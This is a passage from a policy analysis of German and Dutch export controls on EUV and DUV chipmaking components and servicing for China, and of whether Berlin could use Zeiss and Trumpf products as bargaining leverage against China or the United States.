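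### Second-hand parts and the June 2026 allegation

Reuters reports that a market in used equipment helped make the Shenzhen prototype possible. The engineers salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Older ASML lithography equipment was still selling at auction in China in October 2025. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus.

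A used DUV machine almost certainly contains Zeiss lenses. They can't steer EUV light, because glass absorbs it, but they could help a team learning to build DUV optics. Other parts, such as the mechanisms that move the wafer, could be useful for EUV too.

A more serious suspicion became public in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this, telling Shah, Dey and Peverieri (*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of US concern*) that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one.

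ASML had a good argument that nobody could have moved a complete machine in secret. According to Gerstl's *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China*, ASML circulated documents in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 out of service, none of them in China. A machine weighs about 180 tons, ASML can automatically detect a lost connection or unusual behaviour, and customers cannot take one apart and restart it elsewhere without the company's help. Washington has published no evidence for its suspicion.

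ASML's denial about components covers only what ASML shipped, not what a customer, dealer or supplier may have resold. It also excludes parts designed for DUV machines or for general industrial use. ASML's statement and Reuters' account of the prototype can therefore both be true. If each of the 26 retired machines had six projection mirrors, 156 mirrors have gone out of service. ASML may have reused or destroyed them all, but it has not published a count of mirrors like the one it circulated for machines.

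German law covers used parts exported from Germany to countries outside the EU, but it gives Germany much less control over parts already abroad, such as mirrors that left Veldhoven inside a machine. The German and Dutch governments could close this gap together by recording the serial numbers of all EUV optics and requiring customers to return or destroy old ones. The Dutch government would have to write that requirement into its licences, and Zeiss would have to supply the serial numbers. EUV optics suit such a register because they are few and expensive, and one company makes them all.

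### Technical help

A German engineer can normally repair a lithography machine in a civilian Chinese fab without a licence. Only the Dutch national list controls repair know-how, and it does so only for the less accurate immersion machines. Germany could add a national entry that controls its own companies' repair know-how for every EUV and immersion DUV machine on either list. Other EU governments, including the Dutch, could then rely on the German entry in individual cases.

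This would still allow a technician to visit a fab and work with only tools and experience. To cover such visits, Berlin would need a rule on services at particular fabs, as the MATCH Act would require of American allies.

Chinese fabs rely on servicing every day, and ASML provides most of it, with Dutch permission where the law requires it. Washington made servicing a priority in its talks with allies. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, American officials were betting that yields in Chinese fabs would fall to critically low levels without foreign help. A German rule on servicing would affect far fewer visits than a Dutch one, because ASML's engineers do the routine work and turn to Zeiss only for difficult optical problems. It would be useful mainly for stopping ASML's customers from going directly to Zeiss if the Dutch government ever cut off ASML's help.

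### Recruitment

Former ASML engineers contributed most to the Shenzhen prototype. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them, and that they included recently retired engineers born in China. Some worked under false names, with matching identity cards. A Chinese recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

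Huawei recruiters also contacted Zeiss SMT staff in Germany by email, phone and LinkedIn, offering up to three times their pay, according to Taiwan News. Bits&Chips reports that key employees at Trumpf received offers too. Both accounts are based on a Wall Street Journal report from late November 2024. The offers led to a German investigation. Nobody was known to have accepted one, but that was two years ago, and engineers working in Shenzhen under aliases would be hard to identify.

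Export licences are poorly suited to this problem. An engineer who moves to China and works from memory is probably providing technical assistance, which needs a licence only in connection with weapons-related or military uses. Other German laws help a little. A company can bar former employees from joining a competitor for up to two years if it pays them at least half their old salary, and using stolen trade secrets abroad can bring up to five years in prison. But a court victory may achieve little. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

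Berlin could go further and require a licence before anyone with recent access to EUV production secrets works on lithography in China. The United States introduced a comparable rule in 2022 for Americans who support advanced chip production there. In Taiwan, leaking technology critical to national security can bring 12 years in prison. Germany's constitution protects the right to choose one's job, so a German rule would probably have to apply only to a few specialists for a limited time. The Dutch are working on background checks at research institutions, which would control access to knowledge at an earlier stage. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cites a China watcher who called the Shenzhen project a sign of a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

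### The case for controlling components

If no Western company will sell China an EUV machine, a Chinese toolmaker has to build one, which requires parts. A ban on complete machines can increase demand for those parts, because it gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy from domestic toolmakers. Controls on components are meant to make it harder for those toolmakers to replace ASML.

In the United States, members of both parties have taken up this argument. At a House subcommittee hearing in November 2025 on export control loopholes for chipmaking tools and their subcomponents, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) called for stronger controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommends restricting components important for making the tools. In February 2026 House members wrote to the administration asking for countrywide controls on tools, subcomponents and servicing.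 They argued that it was hard to check who used the equipment once it was in China, according to *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (IBS Electronics, 2026).

Germany matters to this plan because American law does not easily reach every German part. CSIS (2025) names Germany among the countries that control chokepoints in the supply chain for AI and chips. It argues that American controls depend on whether those countries can impose their own controls outside the slow international regimes. Germany has already imposed such controls on quantum computers.

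Parts are also harder to trace than machines. ASML can count its EUV machines worldwide, but nobody could count the pumps and sensors inside them. Buyers can use front companies, and a part can change hands several times before it reaches a toolmaker. In 2024 leaders of the select committee alleged that three Chinese customers of Western toolmakers had ties to a secret network aiding Huawei, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*.

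This supports closer checks more clearly than longer control lists. A licence requirement does little against a buyer who lies about the destination, and Japanese export-restricted parts reportedly reached Shenzhen. The German parts that matter most for EUV are easier to track than the typical component because they are so heavy. A drive laser weighs well over ten tons, and the largest mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms. On the evidence so far, the controls on Zeiss's optics have worked, since the Shenzhen team could find many parts of an ASML machine but struggled to get comparable optics.

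### Whether denial speeds up Chinese substitution

Opponents argue that stricter controls encourage China to make its own equipment. A customer whose supplier stops deliveries has to find or develop an alternative, and may not return. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools, because Chinese companies no longer trust American suppliers to deliver. Stricter German controls could make them distrust German suppliers too.

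*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, another CSIS paper, counters that China wanted to end its dependence long before the United States expanded its controls. The timing of China's EUV project does not settle the dispute. The project began about six years before Reuters described it, well before the broad American controls of 2022 but only a year or so after Washington started pressing the Dutch to stop EUV sales. China may have wanted its own machine anyway and hurried because of the pressure.

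China has a strong motive to replace both foreign etching tools and foreign lithography machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers are doing well in etching and deposition but are stuck at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. The difficulty of the technology seems to matter more than the incentive. According to Reuters' sources, the restrictions have slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

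The argument about incentives is weak for EUV mirrors. China cannot buy them now and is already spending heavily to make them, so stricter German rules would hardly change its plans. The argument is stronger for goods that Chinese companies can still buy. A toolmaker with a reliable German supplier of motors or generators can have its engineers work on other things. If Berlin cut it off, the toolmaker would lose time at first, but a Chinese competitor of the German supplier would gain a customer and a chance to improve. Tordoir and Meyers expect that controls on suppliers might slow China down but would not weaken its determination.

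DUV machines are in between. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered its first five immersion machines and that Chinese fabs are now testing them. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. Korean experts have reason to be cautious, because China announced a lithography machine several years ago and Ahn has yet to hear of it in mass production. But a fab that cannot get ASML machines or parts will tolerate more breakdowns from a Chinese machine, and its engineers will help to improve it. Stricter controls therefore have the drawback of helping China improve its own machines, and nobody has measured this effect.

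In the September interview, Rohmund said that extending the controls on DUV machines would only speed up Chinese innovation and that he saw no positive effect. He said the new Chinese machines did not surprise him, since China had worked on the technology for decades, and that Zeiss was still far ahead. His company would lose sales under such controls, so his opinion needs support from someone without that interest.

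Some of Rohmund's other remarks support the opposite conclusion. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that he said in July that without EUV, China's commercial production would be limited to the 7-nanometre generation of chips. TSMC is now moving to the 2-nanometre generation. Rohmund added that China could reach 5 nanometres with DUV machines and repeated exposures, but only with large state subsidies, because the process is complicated and yields are low. If so, the EUV controls have held China back by several generations, and DUV machines keep it from falling further behind. A government that wanted to stop China at 7 nanometres would have a reason to restrict DUV machines further, even if this gave Chinese toolmakers more customers.

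### How much is left to cut off

Another objection to new German controls is that they would have little left to stop. This is largely true for EUV, where a new rule would repeat existing ones. Berlin would do more good by checking customers, tracing old optics and investigating recruiters.

The objection is weaker for DUV because Chinese fabs depend on immersion machines for their most advanced chips, and German law still does not control most of the help that keeps those machines running. Sales figures are a poor measure of how much these gaps matter. One replacement lens or a week of a Zeiss engineer's time could restore a machine that exposes thousands of wafers a week, without noticeably changing Zeiss's sales in China.

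## German parts as a bargaining tool against China and the United States

Germany could threaten to withhold Zeiss and Trumpf products to win concessions from either country, but it could carry out few of these threats alone. In 2026 German officials reportedly counted both companies among the suppliers on which China and the United States depend. The most useful threat against China would be to stop servicing DUV machines, but ASML does most of that servicing. Germany has even less leverage over the United States, because EU law already permits most of the exports it might want to withhold.

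### Denial and bargaining

A government can use export controls to deny a rival a capability, or to bargain for something else, such as lower tariffs or a supply of raw materials. The Dutch government is practising denial when it refuses to license EUV machines for China, and a government with that aim intends to keep refusing. A government that wants to bargain threatens to stop a trade, or stops it for a while, and offers to let it continue if the other side gives way.

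The two aims conflict, because a buyer has no reason to pay for goods it will lose anyway. Suppose Germany makes a demand of China. Let p be the chance that China loses the German goods if it refuses, and q the chance that it loses them even if it agrees. L is what the loss would cost China, and C is what the concession would cost. China gains by agreeing only if

(p − q) × L > C

Suppose losing the goods would cost China €10 billion, and the chance of losing them is 80 percent if it refuses (p) and 10 percent if it agrees (q). Agreeing then saves China an expected €7 billion, so it should accept a demand that costs €5 billion. If China thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing the goods even if it agrees, agreeing saves only €3 billion, and it should refuse. Under a permanent ban, p and q are both 100 percent, so agreeing saves nothing.

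The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a military threat like "stop or I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A government that has spent years telling China it should never have advanced chips will struggle to convince it that compliance would prevent the threatened action.

Germany cannot threaten to cut off China's EUV supplies, because China already gets no machines, mirrors or drive lasers. Germany could only offer to relax the ban, which would defeat its purpose, and any complete machine would still need a Dutch licence. Germany has more leverage over immersion DUV, because Chinese fabs still buy machines, spare parts and repairs.

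Two earlier disputes show how such bargaining can go. In May 2025 the US government told makers of chip design software, including Germany's Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China had agreed to speed up its approvals of rare-earth exports. The requirement had interrupted an existing trade, which Washington could restore with a letter. But withdrawing it made it harder to argue that national security had made the restriction necessary.

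Japan had less success with South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened licensing for three chipmaking materials, including the light-sensitive film used in EUV lithography. Japan cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating. South Korean companies found other sources for some of the materials, and their government paid for domestic production, so using the threat reduced L in the formula. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, when a new South Korean government was seeking better relations.

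### The two lists in Berlin

According to press reports in March 2026, German officials were working out where the United States depended on European suppliers, and had identified ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, among other companies. osna.fm's *Merz Equips Germany with a Tactical Playbook to Counter Trump's Economic Leverage*, based on a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, describes what appears to be the same work. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had asked civil servants for a confidential inventory of sectors in which the United States particularly needs Germany. It included specialised machinery, medical devices and steel products. The inventory was a contingency plan in case President Trump again used American economic power against his partners.

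In July officials were doing the same for China. Colliander reports that they were analysing trade flows, supply chains and company data to find where China still needed German and European technology. Among the first companies they identified were Zeiss, Trumpf, the wafer maker Siltronic, and the equipment makers Aixtron and SÜSS MicroTec. Officials also considered patented medicines, which China relies on more as its population ages, but experts warned that withholding them could harm patients.

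Colliander's sources thought Germany's strongest bargaining tool would include new machines as well as servicing and spare parts for equipment already running in China. The mapping was one of 34 unpublished measures that Germany's National Security Council had drawn up to reduce strategic dependence.

The officials were informally mapping China's weaknesses in case the EU entered a trade war. Neither exercise is known to have led to a decision to withhold anything. The accounts rely on anonymous sources, who may have wanted Beijing or Washington to hear about the work. Semafor's *Germany wants to know China’s trade vulnerabilities* (2026) repeats the July report without independently confirming it.

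Economists who spoke to Bloomberg supported keeping such tools in reserve. Jürgen Matthes of the German Economic Institute said that without them, Germany would lose before negotiations began. In Bloomberg's *Germany maps China’s weaknesses in preparation for a trade war* (2026), Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform said the aim was to remind Beijing that it depends on Europe too, "not to cut China off from technology forever". This bargaining aim differs from the American aim of holding back China's chip industry.

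It is less clear what Berlin would ask for. Rare earths are an obvious candidate. Berlin could also raise Germany's trade deficit with China, which reached about €90 billion in 2025, but a threat over lenses would hardly persuade China to change its whole industrial policy. A smaller, more specific demand lowers C and makes China more likely to agree.

### Refusing a licence for economic reasons

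EU law does not clearly allow BAFA to refuse a licence just to gain an economic advantage. Article 15 of the dual-use regulation requires authorities to take account of "all relevant considerations". Its list of these is not exhaustive, but every item on it concerns security or foreign relations. For goods on Germany's own list, the Foreign Trade Act requires BAFA to grant a licence if the export would not endanger the purpose of the restriction, or would do so only slightly.

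Berlin's best argument would be that a dispute over rare earths is a matter of foreign and security policy, because weapons makers need these metals. The Court of Justice has read security broadly. In the Werner case of 1995, which arose after Germany refused to let a company export a vacuum furnace to Libya, the court accepted that a serious disturbance of foreign relations can affect a country's security. In the Campus Oil case of 1984, it let Ireland require fuel importers to buy part of their supply from the national refinery, because a state cannot function without oil and the interest at stake therefore went beyond economics.

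Neither case would help Berlin much if it withheld lenses to get lower tariffs on German cars, because the court has repeatedly held that purely economic aims cannot justify a restriction on security grounds. A public threat would weaken Berlin's position further. If a minister announced that licences would resume once China lowered its tariffs, an exporter could quote the announcement in court. Slow licensing is easier to defend because nobody has to state a motive, but China has to know what Berlin is demanding before it can respond.

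China could also complain to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid export restrictions other than duties. The rules make an exception for essential security interests, but in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel found that political or economic differences alone are not the kind of emergency that one part of the exception requires. The EU and China both belong to an interim arrangement for appeals, so either could obtain a final ruling against the other, but it would come too late to stop a short dispute.

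The EU has a law better suited to bargaining, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates, and the Council then decides whether coercion has taken place by a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If talks fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures, which may include restricting exports of goods already under export control.

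This route avoids the problem of BAFA's motives because the law openly allows economic pressure as a response to economic pressure. It could cover Dutch machines as well as German parts, and the Netherlands could not block it alone. However, Germany would need support from other member states to start it, and the procedure can take around six months before the first countermeasure. It is meant for answering coercion, so Berlin could not use it to open a negotiation about China's trade surplus.

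### How credible a threat against China would be

A threat to stop servicing has several advantages over a ban on new machines. It affects factories China has already paid for, and the harm grows with time. A government can also stop and resume servicing in stages, for example by delaying software updates before withholding spare parts. If a Chinese fab gives way, its machine can be repaired the following week.

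However, the German government would need the Dutch government's help, because ASML does most of this servicing. A fab could keep running through a German ban on replacement lenses as long as its existing Zeiss lenses worked.

The Dutch government does not control all exports of parts for ASML's machines either. Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm* describes a dispute over parts that ASML sold to Chinese customers. ASML said not every part is strategic, but experts who spoke to the Dutch broadcaster NOS considered these parts essential to the machines. Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, said the Dutch government had no control over their export. Specially designed parts for listed EUV and immersion machines need a licence, so the criticism applies to parts for other equipment.

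Huismans recommended licence requirements for parts because they would give the government more tools without banning ASML's exports. Such requirements would suit bargaining fairly well, since trade could continue while the government kept the option of withholding licences later. If Germany and the Netherlands wanted to be able to use servicing as leverage, they would have to introduce the requirement well before a crisis and grant most applications. China might see even this as hostile, and the companies would have more paperwork in the meantime.

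The cost to the companies also affects whether China would believe the threat. Zeiss earns money from Chinese fabs mainly through ASML, but both German firms sell other products in China that Beijing could block. Berlin has been reluctant to put such sales at risk. *Why Germany's China policy is dividing Europe and weakening its own economy*, an opinion piece from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World that is openly critical of Berlin, reports that economy minister Katherina Reiche took about 40 senior business representatives to Beijing in May 2026, including the head of BASF. On the day of her talks there, the European Commission presented a tougher China strategy. Berlin will have trouble convincing anyone that it is ready to sacrifice its exporters' sales when it brings those exporters to Beijing.

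A US bill, the MATCH Act, could deprive Germany of this bargaining tool. If Congress passed it and Germany complied, Berlin would have to refuse licences and block servicing at the restricted Chinese facilities. It could not then offer to resume servicing in return for rare earths, because Washington could respond by applying its own controls. China would still have a reason to retaliate against German companies, but Germany would have lost its means of ending the dispute. German officials who want a bargaining tool therefore have a reason to oppose the bill, even if they agree that China's chipmaking is dangerous.

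### Why the threat works less well against the United States

The United States needs EUV machines because Intel, TSMC and Samsung are building or expanding factories there. But Germany has no practical way to block only the machines going to the United States, and stopping all deliveries would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea.

The EU's general licence EU001 already permits Zeiss and Trumpf to ship goods directly to American customers, so Berlin has no application to delay or refuse. BAFA could try to put pressure on Washington by excluding the two companies from EU001, but it would have to invent reasons to distrust them.

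Germany would also be vulnerable in the same supply chain. If Washington answered a German export halt by withholding the parts that ASML makes in San Diego and Connecticut, ASML could not finish machines for anyone, and Zeiss and Trumpf would lose their only customer for EUV parts.

Tariffs would be an easier form of retaliation. *Trade War and Peace*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, explains that a US president can use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 against individual EU member states as well as the whole Union. After finding that a country's practices are unfair to American companies, the president can set tariffs at any level for any length of time. A German export ban on chipmaking parts would give the administration an obvious case for such tariffs, which it could impose on German cars.

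Berlin might do better by offering to control exports of more DUV parts to China in return for lower US tariffs or a weaker MATCH Act. The offer would be less valuable to Washington once the bill passed, because Washington could then restrict many of the same exports under American law. Berlin would also give up leverage against China, so it would have to decide which of the two disputes mattered more.

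### Rare earths and a Bavarian coatings firm

China has already used supplies in this way. In 2025, after the Dutch government intervened against the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, China stopped exports of Nexperia chips sent there for packaging. The shortage halted production lines in Germany because suppliers to the car industry had small stocks and could not quickly switch to other chips. According to Colliander, the officials who drew up the 34 measures were responding to this case.

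China can reach more targets by restricting rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for seven of them, including yttrium, which is part of the crystal in Trumpf's disk lasers. These are a different product from Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser for EUV. In October 2026 China was preparing further controls on AI, solar and biomedical technology, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *China plant neue Exportkontrollen für Schlüsseltechnologien* (2026).

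On 24 July 2026 China put Sindlhauser Materials, a small Bavarian company, on its export control list along with 13 other European organisations. Chinese exporters may not sell them dual-use items, and companies in other countries may not supply them with such items from China. The commerce ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), said it acted because the EU had just sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia's war. The listing was therefore not a response to controls on chipmaking equipment, and it came four days before the report that Berlin was mapping China's weaknesses.

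Sindlhauser, a company in ASML's supply chain, makes precision parts and coatings. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) describes Sindlhauser's product as vacuum coating targets, which are blocks of material that a machine uses to deposit thin layers. The other organisations on the watchlist included the arms maker Rheinmetall, a Lithuanian laser company and a Polish maker of infrared detectors.

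The Chinese news site Guancha, citing Bloomberg, reported that Sindlhauser bought almost all its rare earths from China and had done little to find other suppliers. People familiar with the case said the company might close within months if the restrictions stayed. The German and Bavarian governments helped it look for new sources, recycle the material it had and find funding.

China may have found the company through its own licensing system. Foreign buyers of Chinese rare earths must describe their customers, explain where and how they use the material, and provide photographs of the final product. Guancha reports that German companies had been handing over business secrets this way while their own government had no comparable information. Berlin therefore knew less about German supply chains than Beijing did as it mapped China's dependence on Germany.

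The EU raised the case for weeks and then negotiated a swap in which each side would remove one company from its list. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič discussed it in Beijing on 8 and 9 October, at the talks covered in The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*, the EU was to move first, and every member state had to agree. The two sides also promised to warn each other of future export restrictions.

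On 26 November the EU removed the Chinese company Yusha Group from its Russia-related export control list. China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it was reviewing applications from European companies to leave the Chinese list, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). The ministry did not name Sindlhauser, but the order of events fits the proposed exchange.

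If this was the exchange, China used a little-known firm to get the EU to reverse part of a sanctions decision, and the EU did so before it had anything in return. Some officials worried that other companies would ask for the same treatment, and that Sindlhauser would lose interest in finding other suppliers once it could buy from China again. The case gives Berlin a reason to want a bargaining tool of its own, but it also shows how quickly China could respond if Berlin used one. China could put Zeiss or Trumpf on the same list within a day, whereas Chinese fabs could run for some time on the spare parts they have.

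### Paying the countries that China hits hardest

If the EU restricted exports, China could retaliate against only one or two member states, hoping that their governments would press the EU to lift the restrictions. Tordoir therefore argues that the EU needs a way to compensate the countries that suffer most. Without compensation, governments whose companies are exposed may vote against a countermeasure or ask for exceptions that weaken it.

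The Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU seek reparation from the government that caused the damage, but a company waiting for rare earths needs money much sooner. Germany could support its own companies, subject to EU rules on state aid, but smaller member states might not be able to afford it. A common fund would spread the cost, though Germany is the largest contributor to the EU budget and would probably pay for a good part of any help its own companies received.

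Such a fund would have to distinguish losses caused by retaliation from ordinary losses. If a Chinese hospital stopped buying Zeiss microscopes, Beijing might have ordered it to stop, or it might have found a cheaper Chinese product. Generous payments would also reward companies that had neglected to find a second supplier. The EU could limit both problems by covering only part of the loss and paying only companies that had kept stocks or tried to diversify.

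Compensation may matter more to the Netherlands than to Germany if they threaten to stop servicing ASML's machines, because ASML would lose far more than Zeiss or Trumpf if the servicing stopped. Germany would in effect be asking the Dutch government to risk the revenue of the largest Dutch technology company, possibly to protect German factories from a shortage of rare earths. The Dutch government would want to know who would cover the losses before it agreed.
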